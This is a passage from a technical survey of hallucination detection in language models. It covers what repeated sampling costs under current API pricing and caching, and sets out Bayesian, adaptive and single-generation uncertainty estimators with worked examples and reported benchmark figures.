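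Parallel sampling also uses up a customer's rate limit. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a limit of one million tokens a minute for the lowest tier shown. If each call uses 1,000 prompt tokens and 4,000 output tokens, and both count towards the limit, a customer on that tier can answer 200 questions a minute with one call each, but only 18 with eleven calls each.

Prices also depend on how quickly the customer needs a response. According to the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's most capable generally available model has a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50% discount on input and output for batches of requests that can wait, and OpenAI offers the same discount. Batches suit research and the checking of stored answers, but not live conversations.

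### Two bills at list prices

Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. With prompt caching, the provider stores a processed prompt, and when a later request starts with the same text, those tokens cost $0.20 per million, a fortieth of the normal input price.

Anthropic's listed price for storing the prompt is 1.25 times the input price for a cache that lasts five minutes and twice the input price for one that lasts an hour. The calculations below assume that the 1.25 multiplier applies to Fable 5.2.

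In the table, the model generates one answer for the user and ten more samples to measure that answer's uncertainty, as in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. The first two rows show the main cases: a short question that needs long reasoning, and a long document with a short answer. The third row combines the long document with long reasoning. The figures don't include the compute needed to compare the answers.

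| Prompt and output tokens | One call | Ten more, no caching | Ten more, cached | Surcharge for storing the prompt | Extra cost with caching, relative to one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 4,000 | $0.168 | $1.68 | $1.602 | $0.002 | 9.5 times |
| 100,000 and 200 | $0.808 | $8.08 | $0.28 | $0.20 | 0.6 times |
| 100,000 and 4,000 | $0.96 | $9.60 | $1.80 | $0.20 | 2.1 times |

For the short question, caching saves less than 5% of the cost of the ten extra samples, because nearly all of that cost is for output. Caching may not be available at all, since providers usually set a minimum prompt length that 1,000 tokens may not reach. For the document with a short answer, caching cuts the cost of ten extra samples from $8.08 to $0.48, including the surcharge, which makes the uncertainty estimate cost less than the original answer.

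At these prices, the extra cost of ten samples relative to one call is

$$\frac{0.5\,t_{\text{in}} + 50\,t_{\text{out}}}{t_{\text{in}} + 5\,t_{\text{out}}}$$

This ratio approaches 0.5 when the prompt is far longer than the output and 10 when the output is far longer than the prompt. It reaches 1, meaning the ten samples double the bill, when the output is about 1.1% of the prompt's length, or about 1,100 tokens for a 100,000-token document. When caching works, the overhead depends mostly on output length and much less on prompt length.

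The saving from caching depends on the provider's discount. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens, $1 per million cached input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. One call with the long document and short answer costs $1.01, and ten more cost $1.35 with caching, including its surcharge. Together, the ten extra calls cost 1.3 times as much as one call, compared with 0.6 times for Fable 5.2.

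Parallel sampling can also lose the savings from caching. A request can use a cached prompt only after an earlier request has stored it, so eleven calls sent at once may all be charged the full input price. The user can avoid this by sending one call first and the other ten once the provider has stored the prompt, though this takes slightly longer.

Repeated sampling is often expensive with reasoning models because providers generally bill reasoning as output, even if they hide it from the user. Someone who sees a 100-token answer may be paying for 4,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra can write up to 128,000 output tokens in one call, which would cost $6.40, and ten calls of that length would cost $64. Lowering the interface's reasoning setting for the extra samples would reduce the bill. But those samples would measure how much the model's answers vary when it reasons less, which may differ from its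 uncertainty about the answer the user received.

The batch discount combines with caching and halves these figures. Ten extra samples for the short question then cost about $0.80.

Zhao and colleagues argue that sampling is always worthwhile in safety-critical work because a false answer can cost more than the samples. Whether it does depends on how often the estimate catches an error. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong and the estimate flags half of them. Checking 100 answers at $1.60 each costs $160 and catches five errors, or $32 per error caught. Time spent reviewing correct answers that were wrongly flagged adds to this cost. The cost is low for a medical or legal question but high for trivia.

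### What one research project spent

Generating responses was a larger expense for Zhao and colleagues than API fees. They sampled from open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on two GPUs with 96 gigabytes of memory each, which took between 2 and 24 hours for each combination of model and question set. They give no total, but 20 combinations at that rate would take between 40 and 480 hours. They generated the responses once and recalculated only the uncertainty scores in later runs. On the short-answer tasks, they also paid OpenAI roughly $1 to $5 per run for GPT-5-mini to judge whether answers were right.

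Each combination used 300 test questions with ten samples per question, so running all 20 combinations once takes 60,000 generations. At Fable 5.2's list prices, these would cost about $100 with 50-token prompts and 30-token answers, and about $10,000 with 1,000-token prompts and 4,000-token outputs. Price alone does not explain why researchers use small models for short-answer experiments, but it is a more serious obstacle for studies of long reasoning, especially those that need a reliable reference value. McCabe and colleagues used 100 generations per question for their reference value. At 4,000 output tokens each, that many generations would cost $16 per question, or $16,000 for 1,000 questions.

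Researchers can generate fewer samples by reusing them. Mirzaei tested majority voting at eight values of N between 1 and 16. Separate experiments would have needed 52 generations per question. Mirzaei instead generated 16, the number needed for the largest N alone, and drew subsets from them for the smaller values, as Del and colleagues did.

### Falling prices

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work at the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), bases this estimate on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, with a trend starting in 2023. For example, reaching 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than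 18 months later. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts this fall at about 725-fold.

If the trend continues, in about 11 months eleven calls will cost as much as one call of the same quality costs today. Users who need only a fixed level of ability can therefore expect sampling to become affordable quickly. But prices fall at very different rates for different tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold a year on a hard mathematics competition to 1,000-fold at some performance levels.

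A user who always wants the best model benefits much less from falling prices. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4, its strongest model in mid-2025, at $75 per million output tokens, while Fable 5.2 costs $40. Longer reasoning can easily cancel out that saving. When output makes up most of the bill, ten extra samples also still cost about ten times as much as one answer, whatever the price per token.

### Samples that already exist

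Many applications already draw several samples to improve accuracy by majority voting. The same vote gives the self-consistency score, so the uncertainty estimate needs no further generations. Numerical or multiple-choice answers can be compared by string matching. Free-form answers also need an entailment model, but more elaborate scores can then use the same samples. With the same ten samples per question, Zhao and colleagues' score had a higher average AUROC than semantic entropy for all four models in their short-answer tests, for example 0.83 against 0.78 for Llama-3.1-70B.

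Counting how often each answer appears is also a sensible way to choose one. Mirzaei drew eight samples per question and compared taking the most common answer with asking the same model to pick the best. Counting was 17.3 percentage points more accurate for a model with 3 billion parameters on MATH-500, and 1.3 points more accurate for a model with 7 billion, though the smaller difference could be chance. Counting also needs no further call to the model.

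Kuhn and colleagues generated a separate answer for the user and sampled only to measure uncertainty. On free-form questions, Lamb and colleagues also take the user's answer from the samples, using the largest or most probable cluster, which saves one generation in eleven. For Qwen-2.5-7B, with the temperature tuned on other questions and the discrete version of semantic entropy, this raised AUROC from 0.707 to 0.780 on SQuAD but only from 0.849 to 0.853 on TriviaQA.

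The two procedures are scored on different answers, so these figures do not isolate the quality of the uncertainty score. Lamb and colleagues also marked a cluster as correct if any of up to four of its members was correct, which is more lenient than marking a single answer. Still, there is little sign that reusing the samples makes the estimate worse.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

A method that uses more tokens should be compared with plain sampling that uses the same number of tokens. Mirzaei applied this rule to seven ways of improving a model's reasoning, such as planning, self-criticism and debate between copies of the model. The tests used models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. Mirzaei counted every generated token, including critiques that never appear in the final answer, and compared each method with majority voting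 that used the same average number of tokens.

In Self-Refine, for example, the model criticizes and rewrites its own answer three times. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% on MATH-500 with this method, using 2,627 tokens per question. Majority voting with the same number of tokens scored 73.0%. Across 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than majority voting, and ten results were reliably worse. These are small models, and with 150 questions the study could typically detect only differences of at least five or six percentage points.

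Mirzaei measured accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to uncertainty scores. Suppose a method draws five 400-token samples and then writes a 2,000-token critique of them. It uses as many tokens as ten plain samples, so it should be compared with self-consistency at N = 10. The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. If the method with the critique reached an AUROC of 0.78 on Del and colleagues' mathematics tasks, it would seem to improve on five plain samples, but eight plain samples would do better using fewer tokens.

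Generated tokens are a convenient measure because they do not depend on hardware, caching or how many requests run at once. But counting only generated tokens favours methods that process a lot of input and generate little. When the model picked the best of eight solutions, it processed 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens for every token it generated, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for plain sampling. Counting input as well increased the method's deficit for the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 from 14.1 to 16.8 points. Uncertainty scores that use a language model to compare answers have the same problem, since most of the tokens they use can be input. If two methods use models of different sizes, the same number of tokens takes different amounts of computation, so the comparison has to use money or computation instead.

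## Getting a usable estimate from fewer samples

Three main methods estimate uncertainty from fewer than the usual ten generations. The first uses a Bayesian estimator that also measures the precision of its estimate, and stops sampling once the estimate is precise enough. The second runs a small classifier on the first generation and samples more only if that one looks doubtful. The third prompts the model to state its confidence with each answer and combines those figures with the agreement between answers.

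### Bayesian estimates of entropy

Discrete semantic entropy treats the observed shares as the true probabilities, so it comes out too low when N is small, as McCabe and colleagues found. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) instead consider every set of probabilities that could have produced the sample and weight each by its plausibility.

Suppose first that a prompt has exactly K possible meanings, with unknown probabilities b_1 to b_K. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to one, with the same parameter α for every meaning. To update it, one adds the counts. If n_k of the N answers have meaning k, then

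$$b \mid \text{data} \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha+n_1,\dots,\alpha+n_K)$$

Uncertainty about these probabilities implies uncertainty about their entropy, h. The mean of h has an exact formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \psi(A+1) - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha+n_k}{A}\,\psi(\alpha+n_k+1), \qquad A = K\alpha+N$$

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large arguments. The variance of h has a longer formula of the same kind.

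For the ten Sotorasib answers, with counts of six, three and one, the plug-in entropy is 0.90. With α = 1, the Bayesian mean is 0.91 if there are three possible meanings and 1.22 if there are five. The result therefore depends heavily on K, the number of possible meanings, which the user does not know.

Ciosek and colleagues deal with this by treating K as uncertain too. They take 200 training questions, generate 100 answers to each, and record how often each number of meanings occurs. For a new question, they rule out values of K smaller than the number of meanings already seen and average over the rest. The total variance has two parts:

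$$\mathrm{Var}[h] = \mathbb{E}_K\big[\mathrm{Var}[h \mid K]\big] + \mathrm{Var}_K\big[\mathbb{E}[h \mid K]\big]$$

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain if K were known, and the second comes from not knowing K. Sampling continues until the total falls below a threshold γ. (The preprint prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its explanation of γ fits only this direction.)

Token probabilities add another constraint, because a meaning must be at least as probable as all the different strings sampled for it combined. In the earlier example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5 and "It's Paris" with probability 0.4, so once both strings have been sampled, their shared meaning must have a probability of at least 0.9. Ciosek and colleagues discard every set of probabilities that violates such a bound. The exact formulas then no longer apply, so they compute the mean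 and variance numerically. Their entropy calculations took about 12 minutes on an ordinary processor, while generating the answers took over a week on a GPU.

*Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same Dirichlet update and lower bounds, along with a variance threshold, but sets the prior for K separately for each question. This prior is a Poisson distribution whose parameter λ is a weighted perplexity of the first answer. Perplexity is 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and 4 if it gave every token a probability of 1/4. Tokens get more weight if removing them changes the meaning more. If the important tokens were nearly certain, λ is close to 1 and the prior favors a small number of meanings. After each new answer, the method uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the values of K.

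Sun and colleagues also generate the later answers differently. Their method takes an existing answer, replaces an important token with one of the three most probable alternatives, and has the model continue from there. This finds rare meanings sooner but overrepresents them. To compensate, the method adds only 0.1 to a cluster's count for an answer whose replacement token had probability 0.1, before a final rescaling.

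Only some of these steps work with black-box access:

| Step | Used by | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet update and variance threshold | Both | Text |
| Prior for K from training questions | Ciosek and colleagues | Text, and many generations in advance |
| Prior for K from weighted perplexity | Sun and colleagues | Probabilities of the generated tokens |
| Lower bounds on the probability of each meaning | Both | Probabilities of the generated tokens |
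| Replacing important tokens | Sun and colleagues | Probabilities of alternative tokens, and an interface that continues a partial answer |

### An easy and a hard question

A simplified stopping rule shows how the number of generations adapts to the question. Suppose K is 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, each with a prior probability of 1/5, and that all K meanings are equally likely, so the entropy is ln K. If N answers contain m different meanings, the likelihood of K is proportional to

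$$\frac{K(K-1)\cdots(K-m+1)}{K^N}$$

Sampling stops when the variance of the entropy falls below 0.1, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.3 nats.

All the answers to the easy question have the same meaning. The first four answers to the hard question each have a different meaning, and the next six add two more.

| N | Easy: meanings seen | Easy: variance | Hard: meanings seen | Hard: variance |
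|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 | 2 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.08 (stop) | 4 | 0.20 |
| 5 | – | – | 4 | 0.26 |
| 6 | – | – | 5 | 0.12 |
| 7 | – | – | 5 | 0.11 |
| 8 | – | – | 6 | 0.12 |
| 9 | – | – | 6 | 0.11 |
| 10 | – | – | 6 | 0.08 (stop) |

Sampling stops after four generations for the easy question, with an estimated entropy of 0.10. The hard question takes ten generations and ends at 2.23. Its variance rises at N = 5 because the first repeated answer makes 16 meanings less likely and makes 4 and 8 plausible again. The two questions take 14 generations in total, compared with 20 if each had a fixed ten.

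With token probabilities, sampling could stop sooner on the easy question. If the first answer has a probability of 0.9, all other meanings share at most 0.1, and the entropy cannot exceed 0.60 even with 16 meanings. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 0.60 is at most 0.09, so sampling could stop after one generation. This works only for short answers, because any particular 4,000-token text has a probability of practically zero, which makes the bound uninformative.

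The example also shows that a variance threshold can require more samples than a decision needs. After three different answers to the hard question, K must be at least 4, so the entropy is at least 1.39. An application that rejects any answer with an entropy above 1 could stop there. The other seven generations mostly help distinguish 8 meanings from 16, which matters for ranking uncertain questions but not for rejecting this answer.

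A stopping rule also makes users wait longer, because each answer has to be finished and checked before the next is requested. Drawing two or three at a time would shorten the wait but waste some generations. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the rule stops after a few samples, just as it does on an easy question.

### Savings from the Bayesian methods

Ciosek and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-Small-24B on four sets of short-answer questions: TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). Each of the 12 combinations of model and question set had 800 test questions. The table gives AUROC averaged over all 12 combinations, with the same N for every question, so any gain comes from the estimator and not the stopping rule.

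| N | Semantic entropy with sequence probabilities | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.703 |
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.749 |
| 5 | 0.765 | 0.781 |
| 8 | 0.783 | 0.793 |

The Bayesian estimate helps most at very small N, and by N = 8 its advantage is only 0.01. Much of the advantage at very small N must come from token probabilities, because with a symmetric prior, a single answer provides no information about entropy unless its probability is also known. On Mistral-Small-24B, the largest of the three models, the Bayesian method with adaptive sampling needed an average of at least three generations to beat simpler scores that do not use entropy.

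Ciosek and colleagues' method needed 53% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' method to reach the same AUROC, according to the published paper (an earlier preprint gave 59%). At 53%, a question that took ten generations would take 5.3. But learning the prior for K took 20,000 generations for each combination of model and question set. Saving 4.7 generations per question makes up for that after about 4,300 questions, so the method is better suited to a service that answers many similar questions than to occasional use.

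Sun and colleagues report that their method needs about 50% fewer samples than existing methods when the number of samples (N) is small, and that it improves average AUROC by 12.6% with the same number of samples. The 12.6% is a relative gain, from 0.710 to 0.800, over the best competing method at N = 2, a version of semantic entropy that also replaces tokens to get more varied answers. Standard semantic entropy reached 0.800 at N = 5.

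Those averages cover Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B on TriviaQA, CoQA, TruthfulQA and SimpleQA. Sun and colleagues tuned the variance threshold so that the average number of generations matched that of the other methods. Many CoQA questions, which come from conversations about a passage, needed only one or two generations. Most questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, used close to the maximum number of generations.

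They also removed parts of the method in turn, using Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. At N = 2, the full method had an AUROC of 0.855, which fell to 0.823 without token replacement and to 0.798 with a fixed number of samples instead of the stopping rule. Standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.759.

The way Sun and colleagues judged correctness probably raised all these figures. They sampled three responses per question and marked the question as a hallucination if any of the three contradicted the reference answer. If a model's responses are independent and it is right 70% of the time on a question, that question would be marked as a hallucination 66% of the time. Variation between answers therefore affects both the uncertainty score and the label used to evaluate it. The comparison between methods is still useful, but these AUROCs should not be compared with those from studies that grade a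 single answer.

Neither study tested long reasoning, where each generation saved is worth most. Whether the savings hold for larger models is also uncertain.

### Sampling again only after a doubtful first answer

Without token probabilities, a stopping rule still needs several answers to measure agreement. In *Learning When to Sample*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the reasoning in the first response to decide whether to sample more.

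Their method splits the reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, it calculates the probability of each multiple-choice option if the model had to answer at that point. These probabilities are among 32 features of each sentence. Twelve are numerical, including the current confidence, the entropy of the next-token distribution, and recent changes in both. The other 20 describe the text, for example how many hedges, expressions of certainty and logical connectives it contains, and how many words it shares with the question.

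A small recurrent neural network reads the features in order and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the user gets that answer. Otherwise the model generates more chains of reasoning until enough of them agree, a procedure called dynamic voting.

The network needs training examples with known answers, and each language model needs its own network. Xiong and colleagues trained the networks on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, then applied them to MedQA and three other question sets. They used 500 labelled questions from each set to choose the threshold that saved the most tokens while keeping accuracy within half a percentage point of the best achievable.

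Across five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the method used 71.7% fewer tokens than majority voting over ten generations, and accuracy fell by 0.41 percentage points. Compared with dynamic voting on every question, it used 36.6% fewer tokens, and accuracy was 0.31 points lower. Savings of this size are plausible if most first answers pass. For example, if 80% of questions need one generation and the other 20% need eleven, the average is three generations per question, which is 70% fewer than ten.

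The numerical features require token probabilities, including those of answer options the model did not choose, while the textual features require only the reasoning. A network trained on the textual features alone used 13% more tokens, on average across the four question sets, than one trained on all 32 features, with nearly the same accuracy. A text-only version therefore seems feasible where the provider shows the full reasoning, though Xiong and colleagues validated the method mainly on open models.

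If the first generation is wrong but gets a high score, the method accepts it and draws no more samples. Stopping early does no harm if the model would have repeated the mistake, since more samples would not have revealed it. But if most other generations would have given a different answer, the method misses an error that ordinary sampling would have caught.

The threshold affects how often this happens, and Xiong and colleagues chose theirs to preserve accuracy, not to detect errors. For gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the threshold on the MathQA mathematics questions was only 0.20, so an answer with an estimated 30% chance of being right would go to the user without another sample. That may be sensible if more samples rarely improve the answer. But an application that needs to warn users about doubtful answers should use a higher threshold, or at least show the estimate.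 A higher threshold would save fewer tokens.

### Combining stated confidence with agreement

Two samples may be enough if the model also states its confidence in each answer. In the self-consistency experiment described earlier, Del and colleagues also asked their three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B) to rate their confidence in each answer with a number up to 100.

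The researchers compared self-consistency, verbalized confidence and a combined score, which is the plain mean of the first two. When there are several generations, verbalized confidence is the average confidence stated in the generations that gave the most common answer, divided by 100. All three scores need only the returned text.

The table gives average AUROCs. At N = 1, self-consistency is always 1, so its AUROC is 0.5 and the combined score ranks questions exactly as verbalized confidence does.

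| Tasks | Score | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Verbalized confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Self-consistency | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| | Mean of both | 0.713 | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Other science and engineering | Verbalized confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Self-consistency | 0.500 | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Mean of both | 0.738 | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
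| Humanities | Verbalized confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| | Self-consistency | 0.500 | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| | Mean of both | 0.685 | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

In all three groups, the combined score at N = 2 beats either score alone at N = 8. In mathematics, for example, it reaches 0.842 with two generations, while verbalized confidence reaches 0.814 with eight. Since one of the two generations can supply the user's answer, the estimate requires only one extra generation.

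Del and colleagues emphasize a gain of 0.129 in mathematics, but that figure compares the combined score at N = 2 with verbalized confidence at N = 1. When both use two generations, the gain is 0.108 in mathematics and about 0.045 in each of the other groups.

Even the average gain of 0.108 in mathematics depends heavily on one small task. It gives equal weight to 1,351 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, 1,319 school-level problems from GSM8K, and just 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. At N = 2, combining the scores raised AUROC by 0.223 on AIME but by only 0.044 on MMLU-Pro and 0.058 on GSM8K. Without AIME, the average gain is 0.051, much like the gains outside mathematics. The AIME results are also very imprecise. For gpt-oss-20b, verbalized confidence at N = 2 had an AUROC of 0.562 ± 0.232.

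On MMLU-Pro mathematics and GSM8K, the combined score averages 0.816 at N = 2, and verbalized confidence alone averages 0.812 at N = 8. Two generations with the combined score are therefore about as good as eight with verbalized confidence alone.

The wording of the confidence request also affects the results. The main experiments used a prompt asking the model to reflect on how certain it was. In a separate comparison of three ways to request confidence along with the answer, this prompt had the lowest AUROC in mathematics (0.694, against 0.732 for a plain request) and the highest in the humanities (0.714 against 0.700). A better prompt for mathematics might reduce the advantage of the combined score there.

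Del and colleagues conclude that self-consistency does not overtake verbalized confidence with up to eight generations. This is true of the group averages but not of every task. At N = 8, self-consistency was ahead in four of the 17 tasks:

| Task | Verbalized confidence, N = 8 | Self-consistency, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.817 | 0.900 |
| Law | 0.594 | 0.668 |
| Physics | 0.786 | 0.794 |
| Engineering | 0.830 | 0.835 |

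The differences in physics and engineering are small enough to be due to chance. Law is a clearer exception because it has 1,101 questions and its results vary much less between subsets of generations than those for AIME. Verbalized confidence was a poor guide in law at every N, so anyone relying on it should first test it on questions from the same field.

### Why the combination works at N = 2

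With two generations, self-consistency is either 0.5 or 1, so many questions tie. Verbalized confidence can rank the questions within each tied group. Agreement between the two answers still mostly determines the order in the combined score, because it adds 0.25, and verbalized confidence has to differ by more than 0.5 between two questions to outweigh that.

The earlier formula for AUROC at N = 2 counted each tie as half. If a correct answer repeats with probability a, a wrong one repeats with probability b, and verbalized confidence ranks tied pairs correctly with probability v, the formula becomes

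$$\text{AUROC} = a(1-b) + v\,\big[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\big]$$

If we assume that correct answers repeat 90% of the time, choose b to match the measured AUROC of self-consistency, and use the AUROC of verbalized confidence at N = 2 for v, the formula predicts 0.82 for mathematics, 0.81 for the other sciences and 0.76 for the humanities. The measured values were 0.84, 0.80 and 0.75, so tie-breaking could account for most of the gain.

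Tie-breaking also explains why the benefit shrinks as N grows. More generations give self-consistency more possible values, which leaves fewer ties. Del and colleagues also found that the rankings from the two scores become more alike with more generations, so combining them helps less. Giving the two scores unequal weights made little difference, as long as neither weight was close to zero.

Generations after the second add much less. Going from two to eight raised the combined score's AUROC by 0.042 in mathematics, 0.018 in the other sciences and 0.021 in the humanities. For a reasoning model, that requires generating six more long chains of reasoning. Combining the scores also doesn't fix repeated errors, because the mean is still high when both generations give the same wrong answer with high stated confidence.

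### Agreement after long reasoning

Del and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-20b at its low and high reasoning settings on mathematics, physics and psychology questions. For the same number of tokens, self-consistency was much worse at detecting errors with long reasoning than with short reasoning.

One reason is that a single long chain of reasoning can cover approaches that would otherwise be spread across several short ones. A model that reasons briefly may follow different approaches on different runs, so its uncertainty shows up as different answers. With long reasoning, it can try several approaches in one run, compare them and settle on one. If it tends to settle on the same one each time, the final answers agree even though the reasoning contained several candidates. Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often fits this explanation.

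An increase in agreement between samples reduces AUROC if it is larger for wrong answers than for correct ones. Suppose long reasoning raises the chance that a second sample repeats the first answer from 85% to 95% when that answer is correct, and from 45% to 65% when it is wrong. The AUROC of self-consistency at N = 2 then falls from 0.70 to 0.65. Correct answers gain less because they already repeated most of the time, which left less room for an increase.

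Part of the difference comes from the number of samples. The tokens used for two long chains may be enough for ten or more short ones, and self-consistency improves with more samples. The comparison therefore shows that measuring agreement is a poor use of tokens when reasoning is long, but it does not isolate the effect of reasoning with the number of answers held fixed.

Verbalized confidence remained more reliable in the same experiment. The model states its confidence after considering the alternatives, so it can reflect doubts that the final answer does not show. This may be why combining it with agreement between samples improves the estimate so much in reasoning models.

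Repeated sampling has also become less useful for improving accuracy. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that with modern models the gains from majority voting level off early and sometimes reverse when the number of samples is large. When a model already answers most questions correctly, extra chains of reasoning are nearly identical and add little information. The paper recommends saving repeated sampling for difficult problems. Developers who follow this advice will less often have samples they can reuse to estimate uncertainty, so they will have to generate samples separately or use a method that needs only one.

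## Estimating uncertainty from one generation with model internals

A language model computes token probabilities, logits and hidden states whenever it generates text, and methods that use them can estimate uncertainty without drawing more samples. Methods that use only token probabilities need only grey-box access, while those that use logits or hidden states need white-box access.

### The probability of the answer

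The simplest score is the probability of the whole answer, which requires grey-box access and no training data. Researchers usually take its negative logarithm, so that a higher value means more uncertainty. For an answer y with T tokens to a prompt x, this negative log-likelihood is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, give a theoretical reason to apply this score to the model's most probable answer. They start from scoring rules, which penalize a forecast according to the outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for an outcome of probability p is −ln p. The average penalty under the model's own distribution is that distribution's entropy, which depends on every possible answer and so has to be estimated from samples. Under the zero-one rule, the penalty is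 1 if the outcome differs from the most probable answer y\*, and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1 − p(y\*), which depends only on the probability of y\*.

Finding y\* exactly would require searching all possible texts, so Aichberger and colleagues use the greedy answer instead and call its score G-NLL. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. Suppose a two-token answer starts with A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Two equally likely tokens can follow A, while one token follows B with probability 0.9. The greedy answer starts with A and has a probability of 0.30, but the most probable answer starts with B and has a probability of 0.36. In simulations small enough to calculate exactly, with 20 possible tokens and four-token answers, greedy decoding usually came close to the maximum probability.

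Aichberger and colleagues compared G-NLL with five entropy scores, each computed from ten samples, on six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and three sets of short questions. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, the best of the five. G-NLL had the highest AUROC in 13 of 18 comparisons, but in none of the three on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, the model in the study most like a deployed chatbot. On that model, it was only 0.007 to 0.010 lower for short phrases, but for full sentences it had 0.562 and discrete semantic entropy had 0.600.

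The grading method affected the results more than the choice of score. G-NLL's AUROC averaged 0.83 over the six models when short phrases were graded by word overlap with a reference answer, and 0.72 when a language model graded the same phrases.

### The effect of answer length

Suppose a model answers the earlier question about Sotorasib with "KRAS G12C", written as three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.95 and 0.7. The third token is the letter C, where the model might have written D. Now suppose the model instead writes a full sentence containing the same three tokens and seven others that each have a probability of 0.9.

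| Answer | Tokens | Probability | NLL | NLL per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrase | 3 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 1.19 |
| Full sentence | 10 | 0.29 | 1.25 | 0.13 | 1.13 |

The model is equally uncertain about the mutation in both cases. But the sentence looks less certain by its total NLL, and more certain by its NLL per token or its perplexity, which is the exponential of the NLL per token. The total adds uncertainty about wording to uncertainty about the fact, while the NLL per token averages the one uncertain token with others that are easy to predict.

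Some methods, such as MARS, therefore give more weight to tokens that help answer the question. If the seven extra tokens had zero weight, both answers above would score 0.51. LARS trains a small transformer to predict reliability from the question, the answer's tokens and their probabilities. In tests on Llama-3-8B in the survey by Kang and colleagues, LARS did better on trivia questions (0.861) than semantic entropy (0.799) or MARS (0.763). LARS also did better than semantic entropy on school-level mathematics (0.834 against 0.699), but had no advantage on biographies, where each answer contains many facts (0.677 against 0.682).

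Researchers disagree about length normalization. Aichberger and colleagues argue against it because the theory concerns the probability of the whole answer. However, *CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) reports that perplexity worked better than total NLL in eight of nine combinations of model and task type. The tasks included translation, summarization and worked mathematics problems. Answers to these probably vary more in length than answers to trivia questions, so total NLL would reflect length more than uncertainty.

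Long reasoning makes the problem much worse. A chain of 4,000 tokens with a typical probability of 0.98 each has an NLL of about 81. Making the chain 10% longer adds about 8 to the NLL, while the doubtful letter in the example adds only 0.36. Scoring only the final answer's tokens would avoid this, but the reasoning has usually reached an answer by then, and the model may give those tokens a probability close to 1 whether or not the answer is right.

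### Entropy at each token

A user who can see the probabilities of the possible tokens at each step can calculate their entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about the next token. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) combines the mean and the maximum of these entropies. The maximum can reveal a single uncertain token, such as the last letter of the mutation, that barely changes the mean.

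Their Calibrated Entropy Score needs a set of earlier answers from the same model. Let F(z) be the share of tokens in those answers with an entropy of at most z. For a new answer with mean token entropy h_mean and maximum h_max, the score is

$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{F(h_{\text{mean}})\,F(h_{\text{max}})}$$

If the new answer's mean entropy is higher than the entropy of 80% of the earlier tokens, and its maximum is higher than that of 98%, the score is 0.89. One version uses only earlier answers known to be correct, but a version that uses all earlier answers, without labels, worked about as well.

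Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight question sets, with 500 answers for each pairing of model and question set. Among 17 methods, the version without labels had an average rank of 6.29, not significantly different from the best average rank, 6.16. It matched several methods that need multiple samples, but was only slightly better than perplexity. Averaged over the eight question sets, the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B were 0.665 for the new score, 0.660 for perplexity and 0.637 for semantic entropy. For GPT-4o-mini they were 0.678, 0.674 and 0.578.

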